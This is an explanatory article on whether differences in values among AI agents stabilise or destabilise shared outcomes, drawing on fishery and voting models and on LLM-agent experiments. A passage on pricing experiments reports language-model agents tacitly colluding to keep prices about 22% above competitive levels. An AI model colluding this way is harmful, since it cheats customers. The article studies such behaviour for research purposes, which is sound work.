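# How value diversity among AI agents affects the stability of collective outcomes

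## What value diversity and stability mean for a group of AI agents

Suppose a few hundred AI assistants, each working for a different user, rely on one online service that can answer only so many requests a minute. Each assistant can limit its requests, which keeps the service fast for everyone, or send every request that might help its own user. If too many assistants send all they can, the service slows down for all of them. The assistants don't know one another and have no way to agree on a rule. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this example.

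The number of assistants, the tightness of the limit and the assistants' goals all affect what happens to the service. Some assistants may serve only their own user, while others also give weight to everyone else's interests. Research on value diversity among AI agents examines whether a group whose members have different goals settles into a lasting pattern, keeps changing, or ruins what it depends on. Game theorists, political scientists and environmental economists have long studied the same problem among people, firms and states, but experiments with AI agents are much newer.

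### Agents and where their values come from

In game theory, an agent is anything that selects actions according to a strategy, so even a ten-line program can qualify. A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that chooses actions repeatedly, usually with a memory of earlier events and tools such as a web browser. Saying that such an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its choices tend to promote one end over others, and implies nothing about feelings.

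Designers can give an agent its values through a reward. A reinforcement learner receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. An agent rewarded only for its own catch of fish learns to be selfish, but it learns some restraint if the reward also includes a share of the other boats' catch. With language models, developers can instead adjust the model itself in training, often using people's ratings of its answers, and the resulting leanings persist in every use.

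The third way to set an agent's values is through the prompt, the text that an operator places before the task. Experimenters like prompts because they need only a sentence or two, but prompts influence the model less strongly than the other two methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use prompts to set their agents' values in *Human Values Matter*. They caution that this method biases behaviour only temporarily and may change values other than the intended one.

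Language models sometimes fail to adopt the values they are prompted to hold. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 characters from the records of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll of beliefs and attitudes. They gave each character a profile on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. They then had language models play the characters in conversation. More than half failed to express the assigned profile from the outset. An experimenter who assigns diverse values to a group of agents therefore can't assume that the group holds them.

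### Diversity of values and diversity of other things

Value diversity is how much the agents in a group differ in what they want. Agents can also differ in their beliefs, as when two assistants both want a service to last but disagree about how close it is to its limit. They can differ in skill, such as how well they write code, and in resources, such as the quota their users have paid for. When a user switches to another company's assistant, the model, its skill and probably its values all change at once, so comparing the group before and after doesn't show which change mattered.

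The distinction matters because different kinds of difference have different effects. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents set prices against each other in a simulated market and varied one thing at a time. Two identical agents, both told to care about long-run profit, settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. When one agent had poorer data on its rival's past prices, the markup fell to 7%. When one agent ran on a model less than half the size of the other's, the markup was almost unchanged at 21%. A general claim that "heterogeneity" breaks up price-fixing would therefore fit only the first of these changes, and neither change involved the agents' values.

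A group of agents that combines several models need not be much more diverse in its values than a group running on one model. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told five agents to answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand respectively. They measured the group's diversity as the average distance between the answers of each pair of agents, on a scale from 0 to 100. The typical answers of real people in the five countries score 44. The most diverse group running on a single model scored 36. The researchers also went through every possible assignment of 18 models to the five roles, and the most diverse mixture scored less than two points higher. Some of the measured diversity is noise, since random variation in the models' answers alone accounted for between 7 and 15 points.

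Xu and colleagues measure diversity across the group as a whole. Each agent can match its assigned culture fairly well while the group's values remain similar. Across the 18 single-model groups, they found almost no correlation between diversity and how well agents matched their assigned cultures.

### Average and spread

Take four assistants and score each from 0 to 10 for how much it cares about keeping the service usable for the others. One group scores (5, 5, 5, 5) and another (0, 0, 10, 10). The average is 5 in both. Only the spread differs, so a comparison between them is a clean test of diversity. A more common design starts with a caring group and swaps in selfish agents, and that changes the average too:

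| Scores | Average | Average gap between two members |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experimenter here varies prevalence, the share of the population that holds a given value setting. As selfishness becomes more prevalent, the average keeps falling, while the spread rises and then falls. If the service gets steadily worse from the top row to the bottom, the falling average is the obvious explanation, and diversity may play no part. Problems that appear in the middle rows but not at either end would be better evidence that spread matters. The second and fourth rows have the same spread, so a difference between their outcomes must have another cause.

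The spread of values can matter by itself, as a simple example shows. Suppose each assistant that holds back improves the service by half a point for all four, including itself, while each one that takes all it can gains 1 point for itself alone. If everyone holds back, each gets 2 points. If only one takes all it can, it gets 2.5 points and the others get 1.5. If all four do, each gets 1. This is a social dilemma because each agent gains by taking more, but all are worse off if they all do.

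Now suppose a score of 0 means that an assistant counts only its own points, and a score of 10 means that it counts the others' points as fully as its own. An assistant that holds back loses half a point and gives the other three 1.5 points between them, so any assistant with a score above 3.3 will hold back. In the (5, 5, 5, 5) group, all four hold back and the total is 8 points. In the (0, 0, 10, 10) group, only two hold back and the total is 6, so greater diversity lowers the total even though the average score is the same.

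But if the private gain rises from 1 point to 1.4, the score needed for restraint rises to 6. Everyone in the uniform group stops holding back, and its total drops to 5.6. The two agents that score 10 in the other group still hold back, which brings that group's total to 6.8, so the same increase in diversity now helps. Identical agents all fall on the same side of the threshold, so the outcome is either excellent or terrible, while a group with a wide spread of scores is more likely to have agents on both sides. There is therefore no reason to expect one answer to whether value diversity is good for a shared resource.

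### Schwartz's ten values

A single score for caring is a crude summary of what an agent wants. Several researchers who assign values to language models borrow a richer scheme from psychology. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance, and guide people's choices. He identifies ten:

| Value | What it aims at | Part of the circle |
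|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety, order and stability | Conservation |
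| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking their rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle, so universalism at the bottom of the table sits next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and the further apart two values are, the more pursuing one interferes with pursuing the other. For example, pursuing personal success often means neglecting people who need help, and seeking novelty tends to erode old customs. Self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence, and openness to change is opposite conservation. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. In 18 countries, local researchers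 added items they thought the survey had missed, and the answers revealed no eleventh value. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, later divided the same circle into 19 values.

The theory describes conflicts that people feel between their own goals. Schwartz (2022) calls the inner conflicts between power and universalism, and between tradition and hedonism, near-universal. Because these conflicts occur within a person, they don't show that two agents with opposed values must fight, or that two with the same value will get along. Two agents that both prize power, for example, have no value diversity between them, but each wants control over what the other has.

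In Schwartz's scheme, benevolence is concern for the people one deals with regularly, which for an assistant could well mean its own user. So even a benevolent assistant might flood the service on its user's behalf, where a universalist one would hold back.

### What "stable" can mean

Researchers use "stability" to mean several different things, and the four assistants can illustrate most of them. The weakest claim is that an equilibrium exists, meaning a set of choices where no agent, judging by its own values, would gain from changing only its own choice. When the private gain is 1 point, the (0, 0, 10, 10) group has an equilibrium in which the two zeros take all they can and the two tens hold back.

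Even when an equilibrium exists, agents that learn from experience may circle around it or settle somewhere else. In the pricing experiments, two patient language-model agents could sustain high prices, but a patient one paired with a simpler trial-and-error learner had not reached a lasting understanding after 1,000 rounds.

A third property is recovery after a disturbance. If one assistant in the (5, 5, 5, 5) group floods the service by mistake, it will go back to restraint because its values haven't changed. But if a selfish newcomer replaces that assistant, the newcomer earns 2.5 points while the rest earn 1.5. If users then copy the settings of whichever assistant does best, restraint breaks down, so the group is stable against mistakes but not against invasion. The size of the disturbance also matters, since some groups absorb a small loss but collapse after a larger one. In a simulated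 community whose members can starve, Zhang and colleagues estimate the population at which numbers hold steady and the lower level below which the population dwindles away. The distance between the two measures how big a loss the community can take.

Political scientists often use "stability" differently, to mean that a collective decision stays in force. If the assistants' users agree on a quota, it lasts as long as nobody with the power to change it both wants to and can find enough support for an alternative. It could last for years while the users quarrel over it and the service deteriorates.

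Ecologists judge stability by the state of the resource. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is a stock that many users can draw on, and each unit one user takes leaves less for the others. The users' behaviour does not have to settle for the stock to survive, and they can settle into a pattern of use that exhausts it.

Some studies measure the stability of the agents' own values, which everything else depends on. Atif and colleagues found that only 2% to 7% of their characters drifted substantially over repeated conversations. Xu and colleagues found that agents that saw one another's survey answers moved toward consensus and the group lost diversity. Both findings can be right, because many small steps toward the middle will narrow a group even if no single agent moves far enough to count as having drifted. The settings also differed, since Atif and colleagues' agents argued in pairs,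 while Xu and colleagues' agents read the group's answers.

### Stable and good are different things

Suppose several boats fish a lake. If they all show restraint, they take half the fish each season, and the other half breed back to a full stock. If none does, they take everything in a single season and the lake stays empty. (Willis and colleagues use a game with these proportions.) Once the lake is empty, no boat can gain by changing its behaviour, because there is nothing left to catch. If someone puts a few fish back, boats with the same habits will catch them all by the end of the season. The empty lake is therefore extremely stable, since it is an equilibrium and returns after a small disturbance.

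A price cartel is the reverse case, because it serves the sellers at their customers' expense, so its collapse benefits the customers. Keppo and colleagues tested whether differences in patience would weaken a cartel. Patience counts as a value here because it is how much an agent cares about later profit compared with profit now. They set each agent's patience by telling it in the prompt how long a period to maximise profit over. Two patient agents raised prices by 22%, as before. One patient and one impatient agent raised them by 10%, and two impatient agents raised them by roughly zero.

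Keppo and colleagues conclude that diversity in time horizons itself disrupts coordination. Their theoretical model supports this. In the model, if either seller undercuts the agreed price, both return to competitive prices permanently, so the cartel holds only if each seller cares enough about the future to resist a quick gain. Its survival therefore depends on the less patient seller, and two moderately patient sellers may sustain a cartel where one very patient and one very impatient seller can't. The three experimental figures are weaker evidence, because replacing a patient agent with an impatient one lowers the pair's average patience as well as widening its spread. The mixed pair's 10% is close to the midpoint between 22% and zero, as one would expect if only the average mattered. Comparing the mixed pair with two agents of equal, moderate patience would help separate the two explanations.

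## What game theory says about agents with different goals

Game theorists can easily compare two groups with the same average and different spreads, which the pricing experiments did not do. They write down what each agent wants as a payoff, a number that depends on everybody's choices, and then look for the equilibrium. To test a different spread, they change a couple of numbers and solve again.

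### Two boats on one lake

Boat 1 takes x₁ from a lake, boat 2 takes x₂, and X is the total, on a scale where the whole stock is 1. Fish get harder to catch as they become scarce, so each unit caught brings in only 1 − X. Each boat also has some concern for the stock, θ (theta), which is how much it minds each unit taken, whoever takes it. Boat i's payoff is

xᵢ(1 − X) − θᵢX

If the boat takes a little more, it earns 1 − X on the extra fish. It also loses xᵢ, because its whole catch is now worth less, and θᵢ, because it minds the damage. The gain and the losses cancel out at xᵢ = 1 − X − θᵢ. Adding up this condition for the two boats gives the total catch at equilibrium:

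X = (2 − θ₁ − θ₂) / 3

The total catch depends only on the average of the two boats' concern, θ. If both boats have a θ of 0.2, each takes 0.267 and the total is 0.533. If one has a θ of 0 and the other 0.4, the unconcerned boat takes 0.467 and the concerned boat takes 0.067, so the total and the effect on the stock are the same. The boats' earnings do change. Each earns 0.124 in the uniform pair, while in the mixed pair the unconcerned boat earns 0.218 and the concerned boat earns 0.031.

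This happens because each boat's preferred catch falls by the same amount for every unit of its own θ, so whatever one boat adds, the other subtracts. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Independent of the Distribution of Agents' Characteristics?*, give several examples of such equilibria and a general theorem about them. (A Nash equilibrium is the full name for the kind of equilibrium defined earlier.)

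### When restraint runs out

The formula assumes that both boats are still fishing. If the average concern rises to 0.4 and both boats have that level, they take 0.4 in total. But if one has 0 and the other 0.8, the formula gives the concerned boat a catch of −0.2, which would mean putting fish back. Its best option is to stay ashore, so the unconcerned boat fishes alone and takes 0.5.

Here the spread does harm the stock. It also harms the boats by their own values, since their payoffs add up to −0.15 instead of −0.08. But the mixed pair earns slightly more joint income. Joint income is X(1 − X), which is highest at a total catch of 0.5, and the uniform pair caught less than that. The unconcerned boat gets all of the mixed pair's income.

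With only two boats, the limit takes some reaching. If the average concern is below 0.25, no spread gets there unless one boat actively wants the stock gone. Larger groups reach it much sooner. With n boats, the total is n(1 − average θ)/(n + 1) while everyone fishes, and a boat goes on fishing only if its θ exceeds the average by less than (1 − average θ)/(n + 1). At an average of 0.2, that margin is 0.267 for two boats, 0.073 for ten and 0.008 for a hundred. Here is the total catch for groups with the same average concern:

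| Boats | Everyone at 0.2 | Half at 0, half at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.640 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.727 | 0.833 |
| 100 | 0.792 | 0.980 |

The same spread in concern that made no difference with two boats nearly empties the lake with a hundred. As the group grows, the concerned boats eventually catch nothing and can't cut back further, while the unconcerned boats are numerous enough to take all the fish they leave. A result about averages in a pair of agents therefore doesn't reliably predict what happens in a large group.

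### Concern for the stock and concern for the neighbours

The assistants in the earlier example cared about one another's points, not about the service itself. That sounds like a small difference, but it reverses the effect of spread. Drop θ, and suppose instead that each boat adds to its own income a fraction w of the other boat's income. The same steps as before give

X = (2 − w₁ − w₂) / (3 − w₁ − w₂ − w₁w₂)

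This time the total catch depends on the product w₁w₂ as well as the sum, and for a given average the product is largest when both boats have the same w. Two boats with w = 0.5 take a total of 0.571. If one has w = 0 and the other w = 1, they take 0.5, which leaves more fish and maximises their joint income. The boat with w = 1 stays ashore because any fish it caught would reduce its neighbour's income by as much as it raised its own.

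A designer who gives agents "prosocial" values therefore has to know what those values are about. When the average level of concern is one half, making agents differ in how much they care about the neighbour's income protects this lake, but making them differ in how much they care about the stock either has no effect or damages the lake.

### Whether the boats find their equilibrium

At an equilibrium, no boat can gain by changing its own catch, but the boats may never reach one. Suppose each boat chooses its best reply to what the others took last season. In the fishery with θ, the best reply is half of (1 − θᵢ − the others' catch), so a boat cuts its catch by half a unit for each extra unit the others take.

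With two boats this works well. If both fish 0.1 above their equilibrium catch, next season both fish 0.05 below it, then 0.025 above it, and so on. With four boats, each responds to three others, so the errors grow. If all four fish 0.1 above equilibrium, next season they fish 0.15 below it, then 0.225 above it. In general, with n boats, each season multiplies the size of a shared error by (n − 1)/2.

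Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) credit this result to Theocharis, who in 1960 studied a problem with the same mathematics, in which firms choose how much to sell. He found that two sellers settle, three oscillate, and more than three are unstable. The θs drop out of the calculation, so the boats' values don't affect whether they settle as long as everyone is fishing.

The lower limit on fishing changes this. Four boats with θ = 0.2 have an equilibrium at 0.16 each. If they each start at 0.17, their catches go to 0.145, 0.183, 0.126, 0.211 and so on, until they alternate between seasons when nobody fishes and seasons when every boat plans to take 0.4, for a total of 1.6 times the stock. If two of the boats instead have θ = 0 and the other two have θ = 0.4, with the same starting catches, the two boats with θ = 0.4 soon stop fishing. With only two boats still active, catches settle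 at a third of the stock for each.

In this case, value diversity makes an unstable group stable without changing the average. The mixed group leaves a slightly smaller stock, 0.33 instead of the 0.36 that the uniform group would have left at equilibrium, which it never reached. The mixed group is still unstable from some starting points. If no one is fishing the lake at the start, all four boats swing between fishing nothing and fishing too much, as the uniform group did.

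All this depends on how the boats adjust, and Villanova and colleagues note that McManus and Quandt "corrected and appraised" Theocharis's results almost immediately. If each boat moves only part of the way to its preferred catch each season, the catches of ten boats settle as long as that part is below about 36%, and those of a hundred as long as it is below 4%. It can also help if agents follow different rules. In *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015), firms use different methods to decide how much to sell, and adding competitors can then widen the range of conditions under which their output settles. The firms differ in method rather than goals, though, because they all want profit.

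More elaborate learners can also fail to converge. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) examines agents that learn without taking account of their opponents. Even when the game has exactly one equilibrium, these agents can oscillate forever if that equilibrium is locally unstable.

### Potential games

If the boats take turns adjusting, each responding to the others' latest choices, they converge for any number of boats and any θs. This happens because the game has a property that Monderer and Shapley described in 1996.

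A potential game is one where a single function tracks everybody's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its choice and the others stay put, the function goes up or down by exactly as much as that agent's own payoff. For the two boats, the function is

(1 − θ₁)x₁ + (1 − θ₂)x₂ − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂

The two boats' choices can be scored by a smooth function with one peak, and any move that benefits the boat making it raises the score. If the boats take turns making such moves, they cannot go round in circles, because returning to an earlier pair of choices would lower the score. If both move at once, two steps that would each have raised the score alone can together overshoot the peak.

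The θs move the hill's peak without changing its shape. One boat's operator may care a great deal about how much the other boat takes, but that doesn't change how much fish the operator wants to take, which is the only thing that affects the operator's behavior.

The peak of the potential is not the best outcome for the group. Two boats with no concern for the stock end up at a total catch of 0.667, although they would earn more in total at 0.5. The potential reflects each boat's separate incentives, so boats that adjust more efficiently just reach the worse outcome sooner.

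### Two agents that want opposite things

So far the agents have differed only in how much they care. Suppose two agents control the level of a lake, and one wants it 1 metre above normal while the other wants it 1 metre below. Each can pump water in (a positive x) or out (a negative x), and the level relative to normal is L = x₁ + x₂. Each agent loses (L − t)², where t is its target, plus 0.1x² for pumping.

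If neither agent pumps, the level stays at 0 and each loses 1. The first agent can cut its loss to 0.09 by pumping in 0.91. The second responds by pumping out 1.74, the first increases to 2.49, and the second to 3.17. Each move is a sensible reply to the one before, but the agents settle with the first pumping in 10 and the second pumping out 10. The level is then back at 0, and each agent loses 11.

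This is a potential game with a single equilibrium, and it returns to that equilibrium after any disturbance. So agents with opposed aims can produce a stable outcome. The outcome is also very wasteful, because both agents spend effort cancelling each other out while the water level stays the same. Someone who monitored only the level might conclude that the agents were not in conflict.

Two agents that both want a level of 0 have the same average target as the opposed pair, but they pump nothing and lose nothing, so the opposed pair's loss comes from the gap between their targets. Two agents that both want +1 lose only about 0.025 each, because they share the pumping. In general, if two agents have targets of +d and −d, and pumping an amount x adds c times x² to an agent's loss, each loses d² + d²/c. Doubling the gap between their targets therefore quadruples the loss.

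Both agents end up worse off when pumping takes less effort. If the pumping cost falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the agents pump 100 each way and lose 101. Both would gain from an agreement to stop, if they could make it hold. The same problem may arise among software agents that compete by sending messages, filing requests or editing shared documents, where one more push takes almost no effort.

### When goals chase each other

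Some sets of goals have no resting place. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, show how to find the part of a game that is responsible. They treat each combination of choices as a point, and wherever one agent could gain by switching, they draw an arrow whose size is the gain. Any game with finitely many choices then splits into three parts:

- The potential part contains arrows that all run up one hill, as if the agents shared a goal.
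- The harmonic part contains arrows that run in loops. Rock-paper-scissors is purely harmonic.
- The nonstrategic part is whatever other agents do to you that doesn't affect which choice is best for you.

The harm to one boat from the other's fishing is nonstrategic. Candogan and colleagues prove that the nonstrategic part of a game does not affect where its equilibria are but greatly affects how good they are. Changing this part alone can make a game's equilibria coincide with its efficient outcomes, in which no agent can do better without another doing worse. The stability of an outcome and its quality can therefore depend on different features of what the agents want.

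Their example of looping goals has three drivers who each choose between two roads. The loner loses 2 for each other driver on its road. If the runner and the chaser are on the same road, the runner loses 1 and the chaser gains 1. The runner therefore switches roads, the chaser follows, and the runner switches back. The loner only wants an empty road, but sooner or later the other two are both on its road, and it has to move as well.

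The lake-level agents also wanted opposite things, yet they settled. The difference is how one agent's move changes what the other wants to do. When either lake agent pumps harder, the other wants to pump harder the opposite way, and this effect is equally strong on both agents. On the roads, the effects have opposite signs because the chaser wants to match the runner, while the runner wants to avoid a match. Majority votes can also cycle, for related reasons.

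The drivers have an equilibrium in which the runner and the chaser each choose a road by tossing a coin. Candogan and colleagues show that every harmonic game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses among all their options with equal probability, though such games almost never have one in which each player settles on a single option. Most real games mix potential and harmonic parts. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) measures this split with a score that is zero exactly when a game is harmonic, and uses the score to study when learning converges.

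### Payoff correlation and chaotic learning

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated games at random and had two simulated players learn them, to find out how often the players' strategies never settle. Each player had 50 possible moves and kept a score for each. After every round, a player reduced its old scores by a fixed fraction, with a larger fraction meaning a shorter memory. It then added what each move would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves, and played the high-scoring moves more often.

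Galla and Farmer also varied the correlation between the players' payoffs. At −1, one player's gain is the other's loss; at 0, their payoffs are unrelated; and at +1, they want exactly the same things. The mean and variance of each player's payoffs stay fixed, so the correlation changes only how far the players' interests agree, which makes this a cleaner test of diversity than most.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, summarise the pattern, which they extended to larger groups:

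| Payoff correlation | Short memory | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | One stable outcome | Several stable outcomes, and the starting point decides which |
| Negative | One stable outcome | Mostly chaos, with repeating cycles near the boundaries |

Chaos here means that the players' strategies never settle or repeat, and that tiny differences at the start grow until the players' behavior can't be predicted. In Galla and Farmer's most extreme runs, the probability of a move could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise sharply again. The players' earnings also alternated between periods of little change and large swings. This makes such agents hard to plan around, but they don't necessarily earn less than they would at an equilibrium.

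More disagreement does not always make outcomes less stable. Two players with exactly opposed payoffs settle into stable play as long as they forget past play at all. The most complicated chaos appeared when players had long memories and the correlation between their payoffs was about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer say they don't understand why. Partial conflict can evidently be harder to learn than total conflict. Players who want similar things may also settle on a poor outcome simply because they started near it.

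*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible even when each player has only two moves. Differences in how agents learn also matter, though these are not differences in values. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* studies groups that learn at different speeds, and Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, study players that differ in how sharply they respond to payoffs.

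### More players, and fewer neighbours

Sanders and colleagues found that the unstable region grows with the number of players. For uncorrelated payoffs, they derived the exact boundary. Learning settles only if the rate of forgetting, divided by how sharply players favour high-scoring moves, is above √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred. With negatively correlated payoffs, the unstable region eventually covers all parameter values as players are added.

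The formula applies to games with an unlimited number of moves. The simulations went up to five players, and limited computing power restricted the five-player games to four moves per player. Theory and simulation agreed less closely in those games. The claim about large crowds therefore rests on the mathematics.

It also depends on every player affecting every other, which is rare in practice. In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024), agents interact only with their neighbours in a network. They use Q-learning, which keeps a running score for each action and usually picks the action with the highest score. An agent's exploration rate is how often it tries something else. Hussain and colleagues prove that, however many agents the network has, learning settles on a single outcome if each agent's exploration rate exceeds its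 number of neighbours multiplied by the most that one neighbour can change its reward.

Another of their conditions becomes easier to meet as neighbours' interests become more opposed, and if every pair is in pure conflict, any exploration at all is enough. The conditions guarantee one outcome regardless of the starting point, whereas agents with shared interests often have several outcomes where they could settle. The result therefore doesn't show that conflict itself makes a group more stable. A group that fails the conditions may still settle, because they are sufficient but not necessary.

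Sanders and colleagues, by contrast, found chaos in zero-sum games with three or more players. The two results are compatible because the games differ in structure. Hussain and colleagues' games break down into separate contests between pairs of players. In Sanders and colleagues' games, each player's payoff depends on what everybody does at once, and the losses that balance one player's gains are spread over the whole group.

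Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, extended the work to random networks. In one of their games, more than 150 agents settled at a modest exploration rate when each pair had a 5% chance of being linked. When the chance was 75%, as few as 25 could fail to settle. Their theorems assume that every linked pair plays the same game. They relaxed this assumption in simulations where agents placed different values on winning, and sparse networks still settled more easily. They didn't compare those agents with a uniform group with the same average value, so we can't tell from the simulations what effect the spread in values had.

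Exploration can also reduce an agent's payoff, because an agent that explores a lot chooses partly at random. Any group can be made to settle if all its agents ignore their payoffs. Hussain and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much an agent loses by exploring, and they give a procedure for reducing exploration without losing stability.

### Assumptions that AI agents may break

These models give each agent a fixed set of values. The role-playing experiments showed that language models often fail to adopt the values in their prompts, so the fishery formula should use the θ that an agent acts on, which may not be the one its operator wrote down.

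Equilibrium also assumes that an agent can change its choice while the others keep theirs. Copies of one model that receive the same information may all change together. Suppose two selfish boats run on the same model, and each reasons that the other will take the same amount as it does. Each then does best by taking 0.25, and the total of 0.5 maximizes their joint income. Ordinary selfish boats take a total of 0.667. Replacing one copy with a different model could undermine that reasoning and raise the catch, even if both models had identical values. But copies might just as easily not reason this way, and copies that all react at the same moment overshoot.

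Whether agents reach a stable outcome also depends on what they know about one another. Most of the learning rules above are "uncoupled", which means that an agent's rule does not use the other agents' payoffs. Leonte and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Hart and Mas-Colell that no uncoupled rule of the usual kind reaches equilibrium in every game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows that more elaborate uncoupled rules can do better in individual games, but it also constructs pairs of network games where any rule that is stable at one game's fully random equilibrium must be unstable at the other's. These results do not apply to agents that can read one another's instructions or ask one another what they want. An agent in a uniform population may also be able to infer what the others want from its own goals, but this fails when values differ.

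Language-model agents read a record of past events and reason about it, rather than keeping a table of scores. A record that drops old events resembles a short memory, which favours stability in Galla and Farmer's model, though the analogy is loose. Reasoning about others doesn't guarantee stability either. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups of people play a relative of rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead. The players did think ahead, and their choices moved in steady cycles.

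Finally, the games here repeat with the same payoffs every time, whereas the payoffs from fishing a real lake change because this year's catch determines how many fish are left to breed. Leonte and colleagues list games with a changing state among future extensions. This is a serious gap for shared resources, because boats that need fifty seasons of trial and error to settle may empty the lake in ten.

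## What political economy says about pluralism and stability

The boats on the lake each chose their own catch. Groups also make decisions that bind all their members, such as setting a quota, and they often do so by voting. Language-model agents in some simulated towns vote too. Political economists study how a group turns its members' separate aims into one decision. Some have argued that value diversity makes such decisions less stable, and others that it keeps the whole system stable.

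### A vote that goes round in circles

Three agents have to decide whether a river should serve farming, fishing or power generation. They rank the uses as follows:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Farming | Fishing | Power |
| B | Fishing | Power | Farming |
| C | Power | Farming | Fishing |

Farming beats fishing by two votes to one, because A and C prefer it. Fishing beats power with the votes of A and B, and power beats farming with the votes of B and C. Whatever the group adopts, a majority would prefer something else, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each agent does. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

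The order of voting then decides the result. If the agents vote first between farming and fishing, then between the winner and power, power wins. If they vote first between fishing and power, then between the winner and farming, farming wins. An agent that thinks ahead can change the result. In the first sequence, A can see that farming will lose to power, its last choice, so it does better to vote for fishing in the first round and get its second choice.

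Cycling requires some diversity, but more diversity doesn't always mean more cycling. Consider two groups of six agents. In the first, two agents hold each of the three rankings above, and the group cycles. In the second, three agents rank farming first, fishing second and power third, and the other three rank them in reverse. Every use has the same average rank in both groups. On average, two members of the first group disagree on 1.6 of the three pairs of uses, and two members of the second disagree on 1.8. The second group is therefore slightly more diverse, but it never cycles, because every vote is a three-three tie and the river stays in whatever use it had before.

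With only three options, cycles are also fairly rare. If three agents ranked the options at random, the chance of a cycle would be 5.6% (12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings).

### Several issues at once

Most real decisions have several parts, such as how much water the farms may take and how many boats may fish. If each part is one dimension of a space, every possible policy is a point in it. Suppose each agent has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. With one dimension, the median agent's favourite beats every other policy in a majority vote. With two or more, a policy that beats all others exists only in the rare case where the agents' favourites balance one another.

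McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that when every policy loses a majority vote to some alternative, all policies belong to a single voting cycle. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any smooth preferences, provided that no two agents' preferences coincide locally. Whoever controls the order of voting can therefore lead the group to virtually any policy, including, as McKelvey points out, policies that every member likes less than some available alternative.

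A small example shows how that can happen. Three agents share 12 units of water, and each wants as much as possible for itself. They vote on three proposals in turn, and any water left over goes to waste:

| Water for A, B and C | Agents in favour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 (the starting point) | | 12 |
| 5, 5, 0 | A and B | 10 |
| 6, 0, 1 | A and C | 7 |
| 0, 1, 2 | B and C | 3 |

Each agent voted for two of the three changes and gained from both, but they all ended with less water than they started with. The agents all have the same kind of goal, so a conflict over shares alone can produce the cycle.

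McKelvey proved that such paths exist, but not that groups follow them. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that majority voting pulls policy strongly towards the centre of the space, and that plausible sequences of votes will probably end there. Their analysis uses the yolk, which is the smallest circle that meets every median line. A median line has at least half of the agents' favourite policies on each side, counting those on the line itself. A single vote can increase the policy's distance from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius.

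The spread of the agents' values matters because it determines the size of the yolk. Moving the policy 5 units from the centre takes at least 9 votes if three agents' favourites are all 1 unit apart, and at least 87 if they are 0.1 units apart. Similar agents can still move the policy anywhere in principle, but in much smaller steps.

Political scientists disagree about how often majority cycles occur. Grofman and Uhlaner (1985) write in *Metapreferences and the Reasons for Stability in Social Choice* that cyclical majorities are "almost never observed". William Riker had concluded from the theorems that voting results are arbitrary and meaningless. Mackie rejects that conclusion, while Ingham (2013) thinks that Mackie greatly overstates his case and that there are reasons to expect the paradoxes to occur regularly. The lack of observed cycles is weaker evidence of their rarity than it seems,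 because a group may have a cycle without noticing if its members don't know one another's preferences. Software agents that can test thousands of proposals against one another's stated goals might find majorities that a human committee would miss.

### Madison's many factions

The classic case for the other side comes from Madison (1787), who defended the proposed United States constitution in *The Federalist 10*. He worried about factions, groups whose common interest leads them to harm others. He considered majority factions the dangerous kind, because minority factions can be outvoted.

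Madison argued that a small society has few distinct interests, so one of them will often have a majority, and its members can easily act together. His remedy was to "extend the sphere" to a larger country, where a greater variety of interests makes a majority with a common motive less likely.

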